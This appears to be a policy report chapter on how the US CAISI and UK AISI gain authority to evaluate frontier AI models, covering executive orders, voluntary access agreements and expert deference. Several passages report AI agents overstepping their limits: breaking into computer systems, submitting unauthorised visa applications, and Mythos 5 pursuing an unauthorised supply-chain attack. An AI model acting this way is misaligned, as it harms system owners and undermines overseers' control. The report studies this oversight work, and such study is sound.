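The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty ended with the order, but the institute survived because its legal basis was NIST's general research powers and the new administration chose to keep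 it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the department said the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the change and said the core mission was the same. The testing did continue, but Lutnick also told the centre to look for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign models and to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad, which is closer to trade work than to testing.

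The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre the additional tasks of working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and checking Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick credited the president's plan and announced that American AI was far ahead. The finding may well have been correct, and a cabinet secretary's praise helps a small office, but we can't tell from this case what would happen to a finding the secretary disliked.

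### The director, the announcement and the reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, who heads NIST and is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director.

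On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the announcement disappeared from the department's website because White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal article. The agreements probably survived, since Financial Express still listed all three companies among CAISI's partners in August, but CAISI had lost a public sign of the administration's support.

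In June, after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing and working with other agencies. The people who described the halt to the Journal disagreed about its purpose. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. Some resented the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

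CAISI lost ground to officials who took the dangers of AI seriously. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to preserve the center's power and publicly asked for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI may sincerely think highly of CAISI's scientists, but it may also prefer them to security officials who could be quicker to call a model dangerous.

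The halt continued after its stated reason seemed to no longer apply. The White House said in early August that it had completed the testing framework required by the order, and members of Congress began asking that month why the centre was not publishing its research. The Associated Press found in November that it still was not. Publication is one of the few ways a body with little say in decisions can influence them, because a report can reach legislators, journalists and other governments even if the White House ignores it.

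Some work involving CAISI still reached the public. On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre under a research agreement from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best reaching about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, but its private partner published the results, while CAISI's own assessments stayed unpublished.

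### What Executive Order 14409 left for CAISI

Trump delayed signing an earlier version of the order by nearly two weeks because he feared it would get "in the way" of American leadership over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allows up to 30. BGR also found that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

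Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models, which the order calls "covered frontier models". The table shows how the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divides the work.

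| Task | Who has it | Part for Commerce and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber benchmark | Treasury; War, through the National Security Agency (NSA); Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | Advice, through NIST's director |
| Determine what counts as a covered model | NSA director, after consulting cyber, science and defence officials | None named |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three departments, with developers | Advice, through NIST's director |
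| Examine a covered model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government" | Not specified |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later, so the government could see a model more than 30 days before most users do. Under the order, nothing in Section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. A developer can refuse to take part, and the section gives the NSA no power to hold back a release.

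The order does not name CAISI. CAISI chairs its own taskforce on national security risks, with the NSA as a member, but under the order the NSA's director decides and NIST advises. NIST's advice may or may not draw on CAISI's work. Three days later, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security continued the shift away from CAISI. It directed the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing advanced AI, including through joint testing, and left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

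CAISI could still have much to do. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order leaves open who should test whether a model helps someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service noted that it is also unclear from the order which organisations should do the technical work of benchmarking. CAISI's staff could do some of that work for the NSA, and Transformer wrote in July that the centre would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Its tests might then influence decisions more than before, although few people outside government would know.

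The NSA is a sensible choice to lead because it has cleared staff and knows a great deal about how attackers work. Secrecy can also improve a test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs questions they have never seen. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not to hide what level of capability triggers a review.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order's wording leaves the second role unclear. It asks officials to "determine the threshold" for covered models, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which might mean only the threshold or might include judgements about particular models. On either reading, no outsider checks the result. The federation proposes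 that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres depend for money on government sponsors, including the agencies whose work they would check, rather than on AI developers. They would therefore protect better against industry pressure than against political pressure.

The federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give the civilian side of government a visible role again without asking the NSA to reveal its tests. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make NSA reviews compulsory, with Commerce writing the regulations.

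### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day several companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, called the current draft, so the White House may have finished a version by the deadline and kept negotiating. Forlini reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

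Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that foreign governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners and see covered models early. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

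A secret framework can influence participating companies, since they know what the government wants to see, but it is much less useful for building authority among anyone else. A hospital deciding whether to use a model can't rely on a government review if it doesn't know whether the review took place or what it covered. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary process could miss risks if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Without access to the framework, Congress and the public have no good way to tell whether any of these has happened.

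### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary, one-page agreement commits the companies to four layers of control, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and later news reports. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent committee is to oversee the teams that do the checking.

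None of these layers gives government testers a role. The companies hire the auditors, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". Even if an auditor is strict and competent, someone still has to decide whether the auditor saw enough of the model to reach a sound conclusion. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the agreement. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology non-profit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outsiders.

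Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its standing, like CAISI's, comes from executive backing, but the Force is much closer to the president.

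Clayton has already used that standing with Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by such incidents patch their systems and prevent a repeat. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he also said the public wanted to know that the government was requiring companies to address harms. A demand like this can work without a statute because the company has many other reasons to stay on good terms with the White House. It's harder to make such demands consistently, since a company the president likes may face milder ones.

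CAISI could become more useful if the task force decides to verify the companies' claims. Scott Kupor, the personnel director, suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance and pursue enforcement. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their part. Checking an audit of a frontier model requires people who can test such models, and CAISI employs them, though the task force could also send the work to the NSA or contractors.

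In early December, after meeting the companies, the White House set a timetable. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and the independent committee that will judge compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, on about 1 February, so it will have to advise Trump on oversight before it has seen much of how the auditing works.

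CAISI's latest name comes from another order that Trump signed on the day of the Accord. Executive Order 14434 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. It changes no statute, and for now the two terms mean the same thing, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). NIST edited its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. The new term matters less than the publication halt, but it is a problem for a scientific body because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. CAISI's staff now have to describe ordinary chatbots with a word that most of their colleagues would consider wrong.

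### Whether closeness helps or harms

The Associated Press described in November how CAISI reports informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will soften the centre's findings. Others think that a closer relationship with Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

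The events of summer 2026 show why closeness to the president could help CAISI. Presidential advisers decided among themselves what happened to Mythos and Fable, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect. Regular contact with the White House might have let the advisers see its evidence earlier. More funding would take longer, because Congress sets the centre's appropriation and the president can only ask for an increase. Nothing so far suggests that the new reporting line has led to one.

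There is no public evidence that anyone has changed CAISI's findings, but such evidence is hard to find while publication is halted, because outsiders cannot compare what the testers wrote with what officials later said. Burns's removal also gives staff a reason to be careful. If he lost the job because of his former employer, an evaluator might reasonably wonder how the White House would receive a favourable report on an Anthropic model, or a harsh one on a model from a company the president likes, and might soften the report without being asked.

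Much depends on how CAISI reports to the White House. If it sends each assessment to the White House and Congress at the same time, it gains prominence and leaves a record. If it reports informally, there may be no record from which to establish later what officials knew or asked for. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge of the Force will make secrecy the norm. The clearest sign of CAISI's independence would be its director keeping the job after it published a result that embarrassed the White House.

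The November elections could reduce the secrecy around CAISI's testing. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to Lau and colleagues. The chairs could subpoena the testing framework or CAISI's unpublished assessments, but the president would still appoint the officials who direct the centre.

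### The British version

AISI is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute has been part of the prime minister's department since July 2026. Transformer judged that AISI seemed to have more influence across government than CAISI, partly through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI also has far more money and staff than CAISI, so the comparison does not show how much these personal ties matter.

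Still, the British case suggests that closeness to a leader need not harm an evaluation body. Leung can bring technical evidence to the prime minister while the institute keeps publishing research under its own name. In Washington, the White House's best-documented dealings with CAISI in 2026 were instructions to remove a director, take down an announcement and stop publishing.

A new prime minister could replace Leung as adviser, and AISI would lose part of its standing without any change to its formal mandate. Her double role could become awkward if AISI's tests cast doubt on a policy she had helped to shape, particularly now that the institute shares a department with a taskforce for spreading AI through public services. Ministers could also narrow AISI's remit, as they did in 2025.

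## Access by agreement with developers

Even an evaluation body with strong backing from a president or a legislature needs a model to test. AISI and CAISI can't demand one, so they rely on voluntary access agreements with developers. A developer can refuse, and the government of its home country can press it to refuse. AISI faced both problems in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials review new models before British ones.

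### What each side provides

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

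CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement that the White House later told CAISI to take down. Some of these evaluations covered leading models that were still unreleased. But the total also includes tests that CAISI ran after release, so we can't tell how often it saw a model early enough for the developer to change anything.

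Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A finished model will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could have explained. A tester can ask an unguarded version the same question to find out how much help the model would give someone who stole it or got past its safeguards. The tester can then attack the guarded version to see how hard its safeguards are to get past.

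A developer that gives testers an early version of a model has time to fix the problems they find, but it may continue training the model, so the version tested may differ slightly from the one released. Testing the final version avoids this but leaves less time for fixes, because the company has usually set a launch date by then.

The government's main contribution is knowledge that the developer cannot buy. A company that wants to know whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon can't write a good test, because many of the correct answers are classified. Government specialists can question the model in a secure facility, grade its answers, and, without revealing which were right, tell the company which kinds of question its safeguards should block. NIST drafted the May agreements to allow testing in classified settings.

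By April 2026, AISI had similar agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI in May, at the same time as its American one.

### Time, secrecy and the right to leave

The 2024 memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Whatever they say about ending the arrangement, a court could not make either company hand over its next model. A developer that wants to leave can do so without announcing it, by sending its next model late or with its safeguards still on.

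The executive branch can also change the purpose of an agreement after a company has signed it. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had signed under the previous president to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The 2024 announcements were about safety research, but by 2026 NIST was also describing the agreements as a way for officials to follow "the state of international AI competition". Both companies stayed, presumably because they found the new terms tolerable.

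NIST's May announcement sets no minimum time for a test and says only that the agreements are flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Without a minimum, testers get whatever time there is between receiving the model and its launch. When the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Trump's executive order of June 2026 doesn't solve this problem, because the government can ask for at most 30 days and may get less.

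Each side also has secrets to protect. The developer is sharing an unreleased product, and the testers may discover how it works or how to break it. The government doesn't want its classified test questions to end up in training data. Neither wants to publish a working attack before the developer has fixed the weakness, and keeping it confidential until then also protects the public.

Who may publish the rest matters more for authority. A tester that needs the developer's permission can't warn anyone on its own, and if results appear only in the developer's system card, the company chooses the wording. AISI has nevertheless published a good deal under its own name. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that AISI released its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. CAISI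 stopped publishing its assessments that June on White House instructions, evidently not because developers withheld consent.

### Why a developer agrees

Testing benefits a company because government testers may find a flaw before criminals do, and their involvement reassures customers who can't judge a model for themselves. When Microsoft signed its agreement in May, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks and is "essential to building trust" (Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*). She may have been sincere and still left out less flattering motives, which companies rarely announce.

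One such motive is the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the 2024 memoranda came during a growing push for regulation that included a controversial California bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. He may have wanted to head off state laws, but he may also have simply believed that national security testing belongs with the national government.

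A company that agrees to testing may have to delay a launch while the testers work, and the testers may leak a secret or find something embarrassing.

Invented numbers, in arbitrary units, can show how these reasons combine. A company submits its model if the benefits, plus any penalty it avoids, exceed the drawbacks. Suppose it values the testers' findings at 3 and the gain to its reputation at 2, and expects no penalty for skipping the test. It puts the harm from delay at 1 and the harm from exposure at 1. The benefits total 5 and the drawbacks 2, so the company submits its model.

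| Situation | For submitting | Against submitting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government applies pressure | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Submits |
| The home government objects, at a cost of 5 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 | Refuses |
| The home government objects, but the company expects a penalty of 3 for skipping | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 | Submits |

In the second row the company still values the test as much as before. The testers have done nothing wrong, but they would need to offer more than 2 extra units of value to win the company back. In the third row any expected penalty above 2 is enough to change the company's decision. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of facing it, so a fine of 30 with a 10 percent chance of enforcement gives an expected penalty of 3, which is enough, while a 5 percent chance lowers it to 1.5, which is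 too little.

The home government may ask the company only to wait until it has tested the model first, which is milder than asking it to refuse foreign testers. Once the home government has finished, the loss of 5 disappears and the company again has reason to submit its model to the foreign testers. By then the foreign testers' findings may be worth less than 3, because the home government's testers have found the obvious flaws or the model is already on sale.

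### Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which makes them useful to both defenders and attackers. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had access to Mythos 5 before its release in June. But Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

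The Financial Times reported that AISI was among those left out. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In defence of AISI, the Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the previous week, before its public release.

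Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint reported that he also defended AISI's access to other models. He wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, cited its test of GPT-6 Astra, and said that its trusted relationships let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. His point about coverage is fair, but Britain can learn little about Mythos 5.1's capabilities from a test of Astra, and two companies' models may fail in different ways.

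News reports did not name the committee. It may have been the Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was pressing de Zoete for a reply on another matter. In a letter of 7 September, its chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for an answer by 15 September. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and the letter does not mention Mythos.

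Anthropic does not seem to have singled out AISI. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that on 10 September the European Commission said ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could now use Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had promised it access. ENISA still could not use Mythos 5.1. Access depended on whether an organisation was American, so the decision probably had little to do with AISI's competence or its past treatment of Anthropic.

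### The reported request from the White House

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which summarises Politico's report. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was among the officials who had told CAISI in June to stop publishing.

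A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is sensible, because a model that finds unknown weaknesses will find some in American government networks, and officials would like to repair them before anyone else can look. But British networks run much of the same software. If American organisations are already using the model, every week of delay gives British defenders less time to prepare for attacks that use it or a similar one. The official's other reason was that the developers are American companies, which would justify an American veto even over models that pose no danger.

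The evidence for the request is good but mostly anonymous. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg the next day, in an article that Business Standard carried. That confirmation carries more weight than a second leak from Washington would, because it came from the country that stood to lose from the request. OpenAI declined to comment, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House did not reply to Bloomberg. The British government's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies.

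It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it so far, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the American government. But the company may also have preferred a small, domestic release for its own reasons. Either way, it had strong reasons to be careful with Washington. Export controls had forced two of its models offline earlier in the year, and before that, as Farrell mentions, the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the illustration above, Anthropic could reasonably have put the harm from displeasing its home government well above 5.

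The same official said that American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, and of Mythos 5 before that, unless the policy means only that American testers go first. Neither government has said whether American officials had seen the two models before AISI tested them. A written policy might settle the question, but it would most likely be in the voluntary testing framework that the White House has kept secret.

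It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to three models that the companies had launched on 22 September (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI has confirmed only the first case, Mythos 5.1, on the record.

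The timing was awkward for Burnham. He had spent that week at the United Nations proposing AISI for a leading role in international AI safety, and he met Trump there on 22 September. British officials played down the effect of the request. But other governments are interested in AISI partly because it has access to models they don't, and they now had reason to wonder how long that access would last.

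### The return of access in October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only one he named. He said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models as a result of talks with the Americans, The Indian Express reported.

The announcement is on the record, unlike most of the evidence about the request, but it is difficult to tell from it how much access AISI regained. Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, while the only model Narayan named belongs to Google. He did not say that AISI had received Mythos 5.1, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything else. Access may have returned because the American government finished its reviews, relaxed its request or made an exception for Britain.

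Narayan said a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An agreement with the companies could not remove Britain's dependence, and an understanding with Washington would last only as long as the administration wanted it to.

The British government has nevertheless continued to ask for access. At the end of November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged AI companies to be open about risks, and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If several governments come to rely on AISI's tests, a developer could satisfy all of them with one evaluation, so it would gain more by taking part and have to explain a refusal to more governments. The offer could strengthen AISI's position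 without a new law, though it would also give the American government a larger stake in what AISI sees.

### Whether consent makes testers gentle

Critics of voluntary access worry that testers will be gentle with companies whose permission they need. A tester that publishes a harsh report may not receive the next model. It can avoid this without falsifying anything by choosing easier questions, describing a serious weakness mildly, or waiting to publish until the developer has launched the model. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because only the tester and the company know what else the report could have contained.

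Pollution auditing provides good evidence that this kind of dependence can corrupt inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they inspected then polluted less.

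AISI is in a better position than the Gujarat auditors because the British government funds it, so developers can't cut its budget or put its staff out of work. But developers can still decide whether AISI gets their next model, and without models to test, AISI would find it harder to recruit scientists or justify its budget.

AISI's conduct gives some reason to doubt that it has become lenient with developers. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that AISI publicised what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. On 23 October, AISI also published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, one that reaches its targets through software they trust. Anthropic had left AISI out of its latest release only weeks before, and a tester anxious to regain favour might have waited. These findings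 are stronger evidence against leniency than AISI's reports that a Mythos model is a capable hacker, which a developer may not mind because they also advertise the model's power. However, the two critical reports don't show whether AISI held others back.

The main advantage of voluntary agreements is that engineers are more likely to offer informal help when the law doesn't compel them to cooperate. Defenders of these agreements argue that they give evaluators deeper access than a law could. Their best example is the models without safeguards that developers lend to CAISI, but a law could require those too.

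Britain's AISI got Mythos 5 by consent before its release, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited three months after Anthropic promised it access. This does not show that consent works better than legal power, because ENISA cannot demand models under the AI Act, and the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August. A fairer comparison would need a case in which the Commission had demanded a model for testing. Farrell argued in April that Britain had the expertise and speed, the EU had the power to enforce, and public oversight of the most capable models needed both.

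The argument that consent gives deeper access also has a limit, because AISI got very good access to some models but none to Mythos 5.1. If the most dangerous models are the ones that companies or their governments are most reluctant to share, voluntary access will fail where testing matters most. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November, listing the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wanted a separate regulator to hold the enforcement powers, with AISI supplying technical evidence.

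In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the four factory inspectors whom Britain appointed in 1833, after earlier laws to protect child workers had failed because no one could enforce them. He argued from this that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no comparable right of access.

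If testers had a legal right of access, developers could no longer legally refuse them, and testers would face much less pressure to be lenient. The right would help less when a foreign government objected. Britain could fine Anthropic for withholding a model, but if the United States used export controls to forbid sharing it, the company would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the United States, which could take its models offline everywhere, and either pay the British fine or stop offering the model in Britain.

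## Authority from expertise

Even when a body has a model to test, other people need a reason to believe its findings. Ministers and foreign governments mostly can't repeat its experiments, so they have to rely on its skill. A body with no power over anyone can gain authority this way. This authority is harder to take away than a mandate, because a minister can quickly rewrite a mandate but can't order people to stop believing a body that has usually been right. However, most people who need the findings can't judge the skill behind them.

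### When it makes sense to defer

Under Raz's normal justification thesis, it makes sense to defer to a body that is right more often than you are. For example, suppose a minister and an evaluation institute each answer yes-or-no questions about what AI models can do. The minister is right 60 percent of the time, the institute is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44 percent of the questions, and the institute will be right in about 73 percent of those disagreements.

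A minister who always adopts the institute's answer is right 80 percent of the time, but one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements is right only 70 percent of the time. The minister's own opinion is still of some use, because when the two agree, they are right about 86 percent of the time. Overruling the institute helps only if the minister can tell which disagreements come from the institute's mistakes.

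The argument has to be made separately for each person and subject, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. A developer that is right about its own model 90 percent of the time would do worse by deferring to the same institute, except on subjects where the institute knows more, such as weapons.

Raz also thought that on some matters deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a present for a parent may be one of them, even if a friend has better taste. Deciding how much risk to accept from AI is plausibly another for a country. Voters can hold ministers responsible for that decision, which is a reason to leave it with ministers even if a panel of testers would choose more wisely.

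The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued that being right does not entitle anyone to obedience. A client who ignores an excellent financial adviser may lose money, but the adviser has no standing to demand that the client follow the advice. This is a serious objection to governments that claim obedience because they know best. It is less serious for an evaluation body, which mainly asks to be believed. It also describes such a body's position quite well, since a developer that ignores a sound warning from AISI may be reckless but has not disobeyed AISI.

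### How an outsider could know

The minister in the example knew how reliable the institute was, but a real minister has to find out. In *The Problem of Authority*, a later revision of his account, Raz required that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise, he wrote, their belief in it would be "haphazard". Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, objects that meeting the conditions gives people a reason to act as if a body were a legitimate authority, which is weaker than a reason to believe it is one. The weaker reason may be enough for evaluation bodies. An official planning cyber defences can use AISI's assessment as a working assumption if there is some evidence that the assumption is safe.

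Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree:

- **Arguments.** A minister may not be able to judge whether a simulated attack was realistic, but can notice whether the testers have an answer to each criticism while their critics have none.
- **Agreement among other experts.** This counts for more when the experts reached their views separately. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand followers add almost nothing to his word.
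- **Appraisals by other experts**, including degrees and professional credentials.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.
- **Track record**, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all.

A track record can show laypeople who has expertise, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Laypeople don't need to learn any astronomy to see that someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that other people don't.

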